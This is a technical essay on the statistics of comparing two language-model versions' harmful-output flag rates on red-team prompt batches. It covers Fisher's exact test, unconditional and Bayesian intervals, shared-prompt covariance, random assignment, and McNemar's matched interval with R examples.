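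Blaker's interval is shorter but gives a weaker guarantee for one-sided claims. A developer normally wants to say that the new version is safer, not just different. If a central 95% interval lies wholly below 1, the developer can say so with an error rate of at most 2.5%. Blaker's interval divides the 5% unequally between the two sides, so it supports the same claim only with an error rate of at most 5%. Agresti and Min generally favour the shorter intervals but acknowledge this limitation for studies that aim to show one treatment is better.

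#### What `fisher.test` prints

`fisher.test` computes a minimum-likelihood p-value but a central interval, which explains the mismatch in Fay's table. The event occurred in 6 of 18 people in one group and 12 of 17 in the other. At ψ = 1, the lower tail is 0.0303, and the upper-tail outcomes no more probable than the observed one add 0.0134, which gives the printed p-value of 0.044. Doubling the lower tail gives 0.061, which agrees with the printed interval, 0.039 to 1.056, because that interval includes 1. The minimum-likelihood interval that matches the printed p-value would be 0.044 to 0.917, which excludes 1.

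Equal numbers of outputs prevent this conflict, but losing a single output can cause it. If the running example loses one unflagged answer from the old version, the counts become 8 of 200 for the new version and 18 of 199 for the old. The p-value from `fisher.test` drops from 0.066 to 0.044, while the interval still extends past 1. The p-value drops because 18 flags for the new version is now slightly more probable than 8, so the minimum-likelihood method no longer includes that outcome. Losing an unflagged answer from the new version instead would leave the p-value near 0.066.

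The gap can be wider when the groups differ greatly in size, as when a developer compares a small new batch with a large archive. Eddings, in *Fisher's exact test two-sided idiosyncrasy*, gives a table with 2 exposed people among 33 cases and 136 among 15,668 controls. Every outcome less probable than the observed one lies in the same tail, so the one-sided and two-sided p-values are both 0.034. The exact interval runs from 0.85 to 29.4.

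Matching the interval to the p-value can still give odd results. Fay and Hunsberger describe a comparison of 7 events in 262 with 30 in 494, where the minimum-likelihood p-value is 0.04996 for an odds ratio of 1 but slightly above 0.05 for odds ratios of 0.99 and 1.01. The 95% confidence set therefore has a gap around 1, running from 0.177 to 0.993 and from 1.006 to 1.014. Software fills the gap and reports 0.177 to 1.014, so the interval again disagrees with the p-value. The central method avoids this problem because its tail probabilities change smoothly and in one direction as ψ changes, so a developer who reports the total-flags interval should report the doubled p-value with it.

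### The dispute over fixing the total

Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether to condition on the total. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states a mild form of Fisher's claim, that the totals contain little information about the difference between the two rates. If so, conditioning loses almost no information about that difference.

The total number of flags carries a little information about how far apart the versions are. Suppose each version produces one output. If the old version always produces harm and the new one never does, there will always be exactly one flag, but if each produces harm half the time, there will be exactly one flag only half the time. According to Fay and Hunsberger, Herman Chernoff calculated that this information is small unless the two rates are very far apart, and that its share of all the information shrinks as samples grow. *Six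 Statistical Senses* (2022) accepts losing this information because conditioning reduces a problem with three unknowns to a problem with one.

Stern, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *Posterior Invariance of Multiplicative Contrasts under Margin Constraints in Contingency Tables* that fixing either the row totals or the column totals leaves Bayesian conclusions about the odds ratio unchanged, provided that prior beliefs about those totals are independent of beliefs about the rates within them. Fixing both sets of totals does change the conclusions. In a red-team comparison, the developer sets the number of outputs per version, which is harmless. The loss comes from also fixing the number of flags, which the developer did not choose.

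George Barnard proposed an alternative in 1945 that does not fix the total number of flags. The developer ranks all 40,401 possible pairs of flag counts for two sets of 200 outputs by how strongly they favour the new version. Assuming both versions have the same flag rate, the developer then adds up the probabilities of every pair ranked at least as high as the observed pair. The p-value is the largest such sum over all possible shared rates, so the guarantee holds whatever the true rate is. A confidence interval requires the same search at each candidate odds ratio.

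The choice of ranking greatly affects a test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. Fay and Hunsberger calculated the power of such tests for groups of 20 with true rates of 40% and 80%. It was 73% when they ranked tables by Fisher's mid-p value and about 1% when they ranked them by the estimated odds ratio. R. D. Boschloo's version ranks tables by the p-value from Fisher's own test and is never less powerful than that test. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (2025), which extends Boschloo's idea to adaptive clinical trials, explains why. Fisher's test rejects "no change" when p is 0.05 or less, but its real error rate is lower than 5%. Boschloo's test raises the cut-off as far as it can while keeping the worst-case error rate within 5%, so it rejects whenever Fisher's does and possibly in some other cases.

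Defenders of conditioning reply that the worst case may be irrelevant. If 26 of 400 outputs are flagged, the flag rate is clearly nowhere near 50%, yet Barnard's search includes 50%. Fisher objected that a test should compare the observed sample only with samples of the same type. Roger Berger and Dennis Boos later met part of this objection by searching only the rates inside, say, a 99.9% confidence interval for the common rate, and adding 0.001 to the p-value to preserve the guarantee.

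Frank Yates gave another reply in 1984, arguing that unconditional tests look more powerful largely because analysts insist on a fixed 5% cut-off, which a conditional test often can't reach exactly. This problem doesn't arise when analysts report the p-value itself. Most of the paper's discussants, including Barnard, agreed. The argument is less helpful for confidence intervals, because an interval needs a fixed level, and at that level the coarser conditional distribution produces a wider interval.

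The one-sided conditional test is the most powerful unbiased test at every alternative, but only if a random draw decides the borderline cases. An unbiased test is at least as likely to reject "no change" when it is false as when it is true. In the eight-output example with a one-sided 5% level, the test would always reject after the most extreme split, and after a 3-to-1 split it would reject with probability 0.16. In Fay and Hunsberger's example of 1 success in 6 against 7 in 9, the randomised test rejects 70.3% of the time, so two analysts with the same data would disagree with probability 41.7%. Nobody would decide a model release by a random draw, and without the draw the test is no longer optimal.

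In a red-team comparison, conditional and unconditional exact intervals both keep their coverage guarantee if the outputs are independent, so the dispute is about width. Unconditional intervals tend to be shorter, but they take more computing, and their results depend on a choice of ranking that the developer would have to explain.

### Fay and Hunsberger's recommendations

Fay and Hunsberger recommend central intervals as the default because most users care about direction. They advise against seeking the greatest possible power or the shortest possible interval, since methods that do so can give absurd results, such as a 96% interval that does not contain the 95% one. For quick calculation they suggest the conditional exact test. For more power they suggest an unconditional test, which for the odds ratio should rank tables by Fisher's one-sided mid-p value. This keeps the guarantee because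 the mid-p value is used only to order the tables. Where the guarantee is not vital, they regard the ordinary mid-p method as a good approximation to the more powerful unconditional tests. They cite a study of 3,125 combinations of sample size and rate in which mid-p tests at the 5% level typically kept their error rate to 5% or less in 90 to 95% of cases.

They also recommend "melded" intervals, which combine exact limits for each group's rate into an interval for the difference or the ratio. When testing for no change, these intervals agree with the central version of Fisher's test, so a developer can report a difference in flag rates next to the odds ratio without reaching contradictory conclusions. In the running example, the melded interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 0.3 points. No one has yet proved the melded interval's guarantee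 in general, although extensive calculations for two proportions support it.

### Bayesian intervals and tests on simulated model comparisons

A Bayesian interval is calculated by choosing a prior distribution for each flag rate and updating it with the counts. Given those priors, the interval contains the odds ratio with 95% probability. If every rate from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely beforehand, the calculation takes a few lines of code. For the 200-prompt batch, it gives an interval of about 0.18 to 0.98 and a 2.2% probability that the new version is worse.

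Bowyer and colleagues tested this method for comparisons of two language models with independent results, as when an analyst has only two published scores. In each experiment they drew 100 sets of true success rates uniformly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 evaluations per set with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They checked how often intervals at various nominal levels contained the true value. The normal-theory interval for the difference had coverage far below nominal in small samples. The total-flags interval, which comes from Fisher's test, had coverage above nominal, especially with few questions. Bayesian intervals for both the difference and the odds ratio had coverage close to nominal at every sample size.

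The exact interval was also infinite in 43.5% of simulated comparisons with 3 questions, 17% with 10, 6.5% with 30 and 1.9% with 100. Bowyer and colleagues left those cases out of their plots of average width, so the plots understate how much wider the guarantee makes the interval.

The test favoured the Bayesian method in one respect, because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. A Bayesian interval then has the right average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated data from other distributions and report that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal-theory ones, which is a weaker claim than a guarantee. They left out the large-sample interval for the log odds ratio, which had performed well in Agresti's study, because they considered normal theory inapplicable to odds ratios.

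The prior has more influence when flags are rare. Under a uniform prior, a flag rate of 90% is as likely as 1%, which few developers would believe of a modern model. With no flags for the new version and five for the old, out of 200 outputs each, the Bayesian interval has an upper limit of about 0.83, compared with 1.08 for the exact interval. The uniform prior in effect adds one flagged and one unflagged output to each version, and with so few real flags this is enough to change whether the interval includes 1.

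Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham, who showed that the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test equals the Bayesian probability that the conclusion is wrong, under priors weighted as far as possible against that conclusion. For the conclusion that the new version is safer, these priors amount to adding one imaginary flagged output to the new version's record and one imaginary unflagged output to the old version's. With 8 flags against 18, they give a 3.3% probability that the new version is worse, exactly the one-sided p-value, compared with 2.2% under uniform priors.

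## What sharing the prompts does to the total-flags interval

The total-flags interval assumes one flag rate per version, independent verdicts, and two separate samples of outputs. A clinical trial that puts 400 patients into two arms nearly meets these conditions, but a red-team batch doesn't obviously meet any of them. Some prompts are far more likely than others to draw out a harmful answer, servers process many requests together, and both versions answer the same 200 prompts. Whether this makes the interval too wide or too narrow depends on what the developer wants to claim.

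### A claim about the batch or about prompts like it

The developer in the running example might claim that the new version is safer on these 200 prompts. The prompts are then fixed, and only the outputs would vary if the developer repeated the comparison. For this claim, ψ compares the two versions' average flag probabilities over the 200 prompts.

The developer might instead claim that the new version is safer against prompts of this kind. The batch is then a sample from a much larger population, and a repeat of the comparison would use 200 other prompts from it. Both the choice of prompts and the outputs are random, and ψ is defined by the average flag probabilities over the whole population.

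*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for tests of ability. It separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the test's own questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, its summary of that work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an interval for generalized accuracy must also allow for the choice of questions.

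Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks people rarely care about the narrower claim, which is about only the questions tested. An exception is a driving test with published questions, where the aim is to know those particular answers. A red-team batch can also be an exception, if the developer wants to confirm that a fix works against a list of known jailbreaks. But a flag rate offered as evidence that a model is safe to release is normally a claim about prompts that nobody has tried yet. That claim also requires the batch to resemble a random draw from the population, which is a separate problem.

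### Prompts of unequal difficulty

Suppose first that the claim concerns only the batch. Let pᵢ be the probability that the judge flags the old version's output on prompt i, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities over the n prompts. If the outputs are independent, the expected number of flags is np̄, just as for a binomial count, but the variance is

np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term is the binomial variance. The second is zero only if every prompt has the same probability, so unequal probabilities make the count less variable than a binomial with the same mean. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) gives this formula and Wassily Hoeffding's theorem that the binomial is the most spread-out distribution among all such counts with the same mean.

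The variance of the total can be much smaller than the binomial variance. Suppose 20 of the 200 prompts are jailbreaks that succeed against the old version with probability 0.9, and the other 180 never succeed. The expected number of flags is 18, the same as for 200 prompts that each succeed with probability 0.09. The binomial variance would be 200 × 0.09 × 0.91, or 16.4. The actual variance is 20 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 1.8, because the other 180 prompts contribute none. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.3 flags instead of 4.

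Now suppose that the new version has the same probabilities, so that ψ = 1. Each version will have between 15 and 20 flags about 99% of the time, but the total-flags interval allows for much larger differences between the two counts. Even if one version had all 20 possible flags, the interval could exclude 1 only if the other had fewer than 10. The interval would therefore exclude 1 less than once in a million comparisons, far below the permitted 5%.

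Hoeffding's theorem covers one count at a time, so it does not prove that the interval keeps its coverage for every pair of versions. But once the prompts are fixed, the two versions' counts are independent and each varies no more than a binomial count, so their difference varies no more than the difference between two independent binomial counts. The total-flags interval is therefore generally too wide for a claim about the batch. NIST likewise reports that the usual error bar for a single model's benchmark accuracy, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, is too wide.

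In the extreme case, the outputs and verdicts never change, so every pᵢ is 0 or 1 and the variance is zero. The old version would have 18 flags on every run and the new one 8. The odds ratio for the batch would then be 0.42 with no uncertainty, and the interval from 0.155 to 1.051 would overstate the uncertainty in a claim about this batch.

### How often verdicts change between runs

Real outputs vary between runs, even when developers try to prevent it. The main control is temperature, which sets how much chance affects the choice of each word. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable word, which should give the same answer every time.

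*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the prompts received different labels across the five runs at temperature 0, and 12% to 24% did at temperature 1.0.

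Some of that variation came from the labels rather than the answers. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, yet the judge labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently. The three-way scale also produces more changes than a verdict of harmful or harmless would. Across all 20 runs per prompt, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label. That figure fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as full compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal.

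Instability varied with the topic of the request. For Llama 3.1, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Most prompts therefore have flag probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes a flag count much less variable than a binomial. If one prompt in 20 had a 50% chance of being flagged and the rest never changed, the count for 200 prompts would have a variance of only 2.5.

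Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found smaller changes when they repeated tests of four models at temperature 0. Only 12% to 58% of the answers were word-for-word identical, but 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed, and the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled. They attribute the variation to how servers group requests. A different grouping changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Occasionally this changes which word is most probable, and the rest of the answer then differs.

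This grouping is also the most direct threat to the assumption that verdicts are independent, because one prompt's answer can depend on which other requests the server handles at the same time. The effect seems small. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) compared answers to the same prompts under different groupings and found that 0.51% of the safety labels changed. Manual review attributed most of those changes to the automatic scoring and put the real rate at about 0.16%. In an extension to 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%.

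Kadadekar also re-ran 55 cases in which the score had changed. The change recurred in 22 of them with the standard software, and in none with routines designed to give the same result however the server groups the requests. A test for an overall effect of neighbouring requests found none, though it could have missed a shift of less than 4.7 percentage points. Developers can reasonably treat outputs as independent once the prompts are fixed, but they should serve both versions in the same way, because a change in the serving software could otherwise look like a change in the model.

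Most of these measurements come from small open models, and the rates for the largest models may differ. A developer who wants an interval for the batch alone has to measure the variation directly by collecting several outputs per prompt, because a single output doesn't show whether a flagged prompt succeeds every time or one time in three.

### The covariance between the versions

When the claim is about a population of prompts, the number of flags is exactly binomial however much the prompts differ in difficulty, provided the developer draws the prompts independently and collects one output for each. This is because, before the draw, every place in the batch has the same chance of producing a flag, which is the average flag probability over the population. In the example with 20 strong jailbreaks, randomness in the outputs contributes 1.8 to the variance. If a tenth of the population consists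 of such jailbreaks, variation in how many are drawn contributes the remaining 14.6, since another batch might contain 13 of them, or 27.

For the same reason, setting the temperature to 0 does not make this claim more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers true-or-false questions on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of a single score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the answers. At temperature 0, each probability becomes 0 or 1. This removes the randomness in the answers but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

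The assumption that fails for this claim is that the two samples are separate. If the draw happens to include many strong jailbreaks, both versions will tend to have more flags than usual. The two counts rise and fall together, and much of this shared movement drops out when we subtract one flag rate from the other. Miller gives the variance of the difference between two models that answer the same n questions. In the notation for flag rates, it is

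Var(p̂₁ − p̂₀) = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) − 2c] ÷ n

Here p̂₁ and p̂₀ are the observed flag rates, and c is the covariance between the two verdicts on the same prompt. It equals the probability that both versions are flagged on a prompt minus p₁p₀, which is what that probability would be if the flags were independent. Since each version produces its output separately, c can differ from zero only because prompts vary in difficulty. It is positive if prompts that are difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the other.

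In the running example, 6 of the 200 prompts defeated both versions, so the covariance is 6/200 − 0.04 × 0.09, or 0.0264. If we ignore the covariance, the variance is (0.0384 + 0.0819)/200 and the standard error is 0.0245. Including it reduces the variance by 44% and the standard error to 0.0184. Two separate samples would need about 356 prompts each to match the precision of the 200 shared prompts.

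The gain depends on how much the versions' failures overlap. The table below keeps the flag counts at 18 and 8 and varies the overlap.

| Prompts that defeat both versions | Covariance | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0036 | 0.0252 |
| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0242 |
| 3 | 0.0114 | 0.0221 |
| 6 (observed) | 0.0264 | 0.0184 |
| 8 | 0.0364 | 0.0154 |

The unmatched formula gives 0.0245 in every row. It overstates the uncertainty in all rows but the top one, where it understates it slightly.

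The total-flags interval uses only the unmatched counts, so it has the same fault. A nominal 95% margin calculated from a standard error of 0.0245, when the true value is 0.0184, has coverage of about 99%. Whole-number counts widen the interval further. In a large-sample calculation, ignoring the overlap gives an interval for ψ of 0.179 to 0.993, while subtracting the covariance gives about 0.22 to 0.80. The narrower interval has no coverage guarantee, but it suggests that the evidence for the new version is considerably stronger than the total-flags interval implies. The matched interval uses the pairing and has an exact coverage guarantee, though for a different odds ratio.

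The covariance is usually positive. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models on tests of ability and found that the variance of a paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score, which is about half what two separate samples would give. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, pairing typically reduces the standard error of a difference from 6% to 4%. Wang expects larger gains for closely related models, as two successive versions of one model usually are.

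Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in safety data, where they first reached the wrong conclusion by ignoring the shared prompts. Their four models refused between 91% and 99% of 100 disguised harmful requests. In simulations that treated the models as independent binomial samples, four identical models often differed by that much (p = 0.12). When the simulations gave each prompt the same difficulty for all four models, the refusal rates differed less, and the observed spread was harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.03).

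The covariance can be negative if an update closes some weaknesses and opens others, so that the versions fail on different prompts. This hardly matters when flags are rare. With rates of 9% and 4%, the covariance cannot fall below −0.0036, so the standard error rises from 0.0245 to at most 0.0252. The effect could be much larger when flag rates are high. If each version failed on half of the population and no prompt defeated both, the true variance would be twice the unmatched one, and a nominal 95% interval would have only about 83% coverage. Successive versions of one model are unlikely to behave like this, but the developer can check by counting the prompts that defeated both. If that count is less than the product of the two flag counts divided by n (0.72 in the running example), the unmatched interval may be too narrow.

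All of this assumes that the developer draws the prompts one at a time. Drawing them in families can make an interval too narrow, and running both versions on the same batch does not necessarily correct this.

### Assigning each prompt to one version at random

A single batch produces the hypergeometric distribution if the developer randomly chooses 100 of the 200 prompts for the new version and gives the other 100 to the old one, rather than giving every prompt to both versions.

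Suppose each prompt would receive the same verdict whichever version answered it. If the judge flags 13 outputs in all, the same 13 prompts would have produced flags under any assignment, and only the number of them that went to the new version is random. Every choice of 100 of the 200 prompts for the new version was equally likely, so that number follows the ordinary hypergeometric distribution. If 4 of the 13 went to the new version, the one-sided p-value is the probability of 4 or fewer, which is 0.125.

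This permutation argument doesn't depend on where the prompts came from. They can differ in difficulty, resemble one another, or be whatever a tester had available, because the only randomness the argument uses is the developer's random assignment. Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*, prove that the result is numerically identical to Fisher's exact test, although Fisher justified fixing the totals quite differently. Agresti recommends the same reasoning for medical studies whose subjects are not a random sample. If a drug does nothing, the same number of patients would have recovered however the researchers had divided them.

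The argument still holds when outputs are random. If a prompt has the same flag probability under both versions, we can treat its verdict as drawn at random before the assignment. The argument does require that sending one prompt to the new version does not change the answers to other prompts. The small effects of server grouping could violate this in rare cases.

This justification for the calculation requires random assignment. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) calls Fisher's exact test a randomization test only when treatments were assigned at random, and a "quasi-randomization test" otherwise. On a shared batch, it is a quasi-randomization test because both versions answer every prompt, so there is no assignment to reshuffle.

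Few updates leave every verdict unchanged. In the running example, the judge flagged only the old version on 12 prompts and only the new version on 2. A developer would usually prefer to test whether the two versions are equally safe on average, allowing the new one to be better on some prompts and worse on others. *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, November 2026) proves that Fisher's exact test is valid for this weaker hypothesis too, if each version gets exactly half of the prompts. For unequal splits, it proves that doubling the one-sided p-value keeps the error rate within its limit.

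#### Why an interval needs more than the test

A confidence interval also requires testing odds ratios other than 1, and random assignment is not enough for that. If the version makes no difference, the developer knows that each prompt would have received the same verdict from the other version. If ψ is 0.5, some verdicts would have changed, but the developer can't tell which ones from the hypothesis. The total-flags interval avoids this problem by assuming binomial counts with one flag rate per version. Ding and Dasgupta point out that randomization cannot justify that binomial model.

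*Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (Li and Ding, 2015) constructs intervals using only the randomness in how prompts are assigned to versions. The simplest method treats each half as a random sample of the batch. From the 4 flags in the new version's half, an ordinary hypergeometric calculation gives exact limits for the number of flags that version would have had on all 200 prompts. The same calculation gives limits for the old version. If each pair of limits has 97.5% coverage, both pairs contain the true totals at least 95% of the time, and together they bound the difference in flag rates.

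A tighter method considers every possible division of the batch into prompts that would defeat both versions, only the old one, only the new one, or neither. It tests each division that could have produced the data and keeps those that the test does not reject. In one of Li and Ding's examples, 20 units are split evenly, with 6 events in the treated half and 4 in the other. The simple method gives an interval for the treatment's net effect on all 20 units that runs from 6 fewer events to 12 more. The tighter method narrows this to between 4 fewer and 10 more, but it requires 308 tests.

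#### What splitting loses

Splitting the batch halves the number of outputs per version and removes the covariance between the versions' results. At flag rates of 9% and 4%, the usual standard error of the difference is 0.035 with 100 prompts per version, almost twice the 0.0184 when both versions share all 200. With 4 flags against 9, the total-flags interval runs from 0.09 to 1.58, compared with 0.155 to 1.051 for the full batch. A split design would need about 713 prompts and 713 outputs to match the precision of the shared batch, which uses 200 prompts and 400 outputs.

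The usual formula somewhat overstates the uncertainty of a split when the claim concerns only the batch. Ding and Dasgupta show that it omits a term that reduces the variance whenever the effect differs from prompt to prompt. If outputs never changed and the matched table gave every prompt's true verdicts, the correct standard error for the split would be 0.029. But running both versions on every prompt would then give the batch's odds ratio without error, so splitting the prompts would be the only source of uncertainty.

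Random splitting is therefore a poor choice for a fixed list of prompts that a developer can send to both versions, since a model answers a prompt afresh each time. It is more useful when people improvise the attacks in conversation, because a tester who has just broken the old version will remember how when testing the new one.

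## The exact interval for matched prompts

When both versions answer the same prompts, the developer can compare them one prompt at a time. In the running example, the judge flagged only the old version on 12 prompts and only the new version on 2. These 14 discordant prompts give the matched interval, an exact interval for the within-prompt odds ratio φ. This ratio compares the two versions' odds of harm on the same prompt.

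### Cancelling each prompt's difficulty

The derivation lets every prompt have its own difficulty. Let ωᵢ be the odds that the judge flags the old version's output on prompt i. Suppose that the update multiplies these odds by the same factor on every prompt, so that the new version's odds are φωᵢ. Suppose also that the two outputs are independent once the prompt is fixed. The probabilities of the two kinds of discordance are then

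P(only the new version flagged) = φωᵢ ÷ [(1 + φωᵢ)(1 + ωᵢ)]

P(only the old version flagged) = ωᵢ ÷ [(1 + φωᵢ)(1 + ωᵢ)]

The first probability is φ times the second, whatever ωᵢ is. If we know that the judge flagged exactly one version on a prompt, the probability that it was the new one is therefore

θ = φ ÷ (1 + φ)

The prompt's difficulty has cancelled, just as the general level of harm cancelled from the total-flags interval. This is the same calculation with one output per version and a total of one flag. Difficulty affects how likely a prompt is to be discordant, but not which version fails when the prompt is discordant.

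A prompt on which the judge flags both versions, or neither, gives no information about φ, because two flags or no flags can be divided between two outputs in only one way. On each discordant prompt, where the judge flags exactly one version, the flagged version is independently the new one with probability θ. Given d discordant prompts, the number on which only the new version failed is therefore binomial with d trials and probability θ. Since φ = θ/(1 − θ), applying this formula to the endpoints of an exact 95% interval for θ gives an exact 95% interval for φ. The coverage is at least 95% for every possible set of discordant prompts, so it is at least 95% overall.

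This argument requires φ to be the same for every prompt, which is a strong assumption. It fails, for example, when an update closes one kind of jailbreak and doesn't affect the others. The argument doesn't otherwise restrict how the prompts differ, and they don't have to be a random sample.

### Prompts drawn from a population

The prompts don't need to share a common φ if the developer draws them independently from a population. Before the draw, the probability that only the new version fails is the same for every prompt, and so is the probability that only the old version fails. Given the number of discordant prompts, the number on which only the new version fails is again binomial, and φ is now the ratio of those two probabilities. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* defines the matched odds ratio in this way.

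If the odds ratio varies from prompt to prompt, this φ is a weighted average of the prompts' values. Each prompt's weight is its probability of defeating only the old version, so a prompt has zero weight if the old version always resists it or if both versions always fail on it.

Under the population argument, the test can also be used to compare the two versions' flag rates. The new version's flag rate minus the old version's equals the probability that only the new version fails minus the probability that only the old one does, so the rates are equal exactly when φ = 1. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to test whether a modified model has become less accurate. It treats any randomness in a model's outputs as part of the random draw of the question, so the argument also covers models whose answers to the same question vary.

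If the prompts are fixed and φ varies among them, the count is no longer exactly binomial. Given which prompts are discordant, Hoeffding's theorem applies again, and the count varies less than a binomial with the same mean. The interval is then generally wide enough for the average θ over those prompts, but this average is less useful than a common φ.

### Two prompts against twelve

For the running example, the estimate of φ is 2/12, or 0.17. The usual exact limits for a binomial probability, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, come from the same tail equations as before:

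- at the lower limit for θ, the probability of 2 or more out of 14 is 0.025, which gives θ = 0.018;
- at the upper limit for θ, the probability of 2 or fewer out of 14 is 0.025, which gives θ = 0.428.

Dividing each limit by 1 minus itself gives a 95% matched interval for φ from 0.018 to 0.75.

If there is no change between versions (φ = 1), each discordant prompt is equally likely to go either way. Of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible outcomes for 14 discordant prompts, 1 + 14 + 91 = 106 have 0, 1 or 2 prompts going in a given direction. Doubling 106/16,384 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.013. This is the exact form of a test that Quinn McNemar described in 1947. Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.066 on the same 400 verdicts.

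The difference comes from the overlap between the versions' failures. In the next table, the totals stay at 18 and 8 flags, and only the number of prompts that both versions failed changes. Every row has the same total-flags interval, 0.155 to 1.051.

| Prompts that defeat both | Only new flagged | Only old flagged | Estimate of φ | 95% matched interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 18 | 0.44 | 0.17 to 1.07 | 0.076 |
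| 1 | 7 | 17 | 0.41 | 0.14 to 1.04 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.96 | 0.041 |
| 6 (observed) | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.018 to 0.75 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 to 0.45 | 0.002 |

With one shared failure, the matched p-value of 0.064 is very close to Fisher's 0.066. Two unrelated sets of failures would share about one failure by chance, so pairing adds almost nothing here. As the overlap grows, fewer prompts are discordant, but their split between the two versions becomes more lopsided, and the evidence for a change gets stronger.

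#### Software and table layout

In R, `binom.test(2, 14)` gives the p-value and the limits for θ. The exact2x2 package converts them to odds ratios:

```
mcnemar.exact(matrix(c(6, 12, 2, 180), nrow = 2))
```

The new version must be in the rows of a matched table, because transposing the table inverts φ, whereas the odds ratio of an unmatched table stays the same. The worked example in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) transposes its table by accident. It has 44 pairs of twins. In 9 pairs only the treated twin passed, and in 2 only the untreated twin did, so the odds ratio for treatment should be 4.5. But the code fills the matrix by column, which transposes the printed table, so R returns 0.22. The p-value is 0.065 either way.

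Analysts should also check that their software uses the exact test. R's `mcnemar.test` uses a large-sample approximation, and for Fay's twin data it gives a p-value of 0.070 with its default continuity correction and 0.035 without it.

The matched analysis avoids two of the problems with Fisher's test. At φ = 1 the binomial distribution is symmetric, so the central, minimum-likelihood and Blaker methods all give the same p-value, as Fay proves, and the central interval always agrees with that p-value. The binomial limits are standard quantiles of the beta distribution, which software computes accurately, so they avoid the rounding error that affected very large limits in `fisher.test`.

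### Why φ and ψ are different quantities

The running example gives 0.17 for φ and 0.42 for ψ. Sampling error could account for some of that gap, but the two odds ratios would usually differ even in an infinitely large batch.

Suppose half the prompts are strong attacks, which succeed against the old version with probability 0.8, and half are weak attacks, which succeed with probability 0.2. The update multiplies the odds of harm by 0.25 on every prompt.

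| | Old flag rate | New flag rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Weak attacks | 0.20 | 0.059 | 0.25 |
| All prompts | 0.50 | 0.279 | 0.39 |

The odds ratio is 0.25 in both groups and 0.39 for the whole batch. There is no confounding, because both versions answer the same prompts. The odds ratios differ because the flag rate for the batch is an average of probabilities, and odds are not a linear function of probability. Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. The difference in flag rates for the batch, by contrast, is the average of the group differences. The rate falls by 30 points in one group, 14 in the other, and 22 overall.

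When φ is the same for all prompts, ψ lies between φ and 1. The two are equal if all prompts are equally difficult, and nearly equal if success is rare on every prompt. A low overall flag rate does not guarantee that they are close. The earlier batch with 20 strong jailbreaks had an old flag rate of only 9%, although each jailbreak succeeded with probability 0.9. If φ is 0.1, each of those 20 jailbreaks succeeds against the new version with probability 0.47, and the new version's overall flag rate is 4.7%. The batch-wide odds ratio ψ is then 0.50, five times φ.

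*Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* gives a made-up example in which the two odds ratios are nearly equal. Of 46 patients, 20 respond to both the drug and the placebo, 15 only to the drug, 6 only to the placebo, and 5 to neither. The matched odds ratio is 15/6, or 2.5, and the one from the overall response rates is 2.45. They are close because responding to one treatment is almost unrelated to responding to the other, as if all patients were equally likely to respond, which is rarely the case for prompts in a red-team batch.

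φ is also hard to interpret for language models. Saying that an update multiplies the odds of harm by 0.17 "on the same prompt" makes sense if the old version fails on that prompt some of the time. If it always or never fails, its odds are infinite or zero. Larsen's repeated runs suggest that many prompts are near one of these extremes. For those prompts, φ is best understood as the ratio of the frequencies of the two kinds of discordance in the population, which is less intuitive than an effect on a typical prompt.

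### Which quantity to report

The right quantity depends on the question.

| Question | Quantity | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Is there evidence that the flag rate changed? | Exact matched p-value | 0.013 |
| How much less harm would prompts like these produce? | Difference in flag rates, or ψ | 5 points lower; 0.42 |
| How did the odds change on a given prompt? | φ, if a common φ is plausible | 0.17 |

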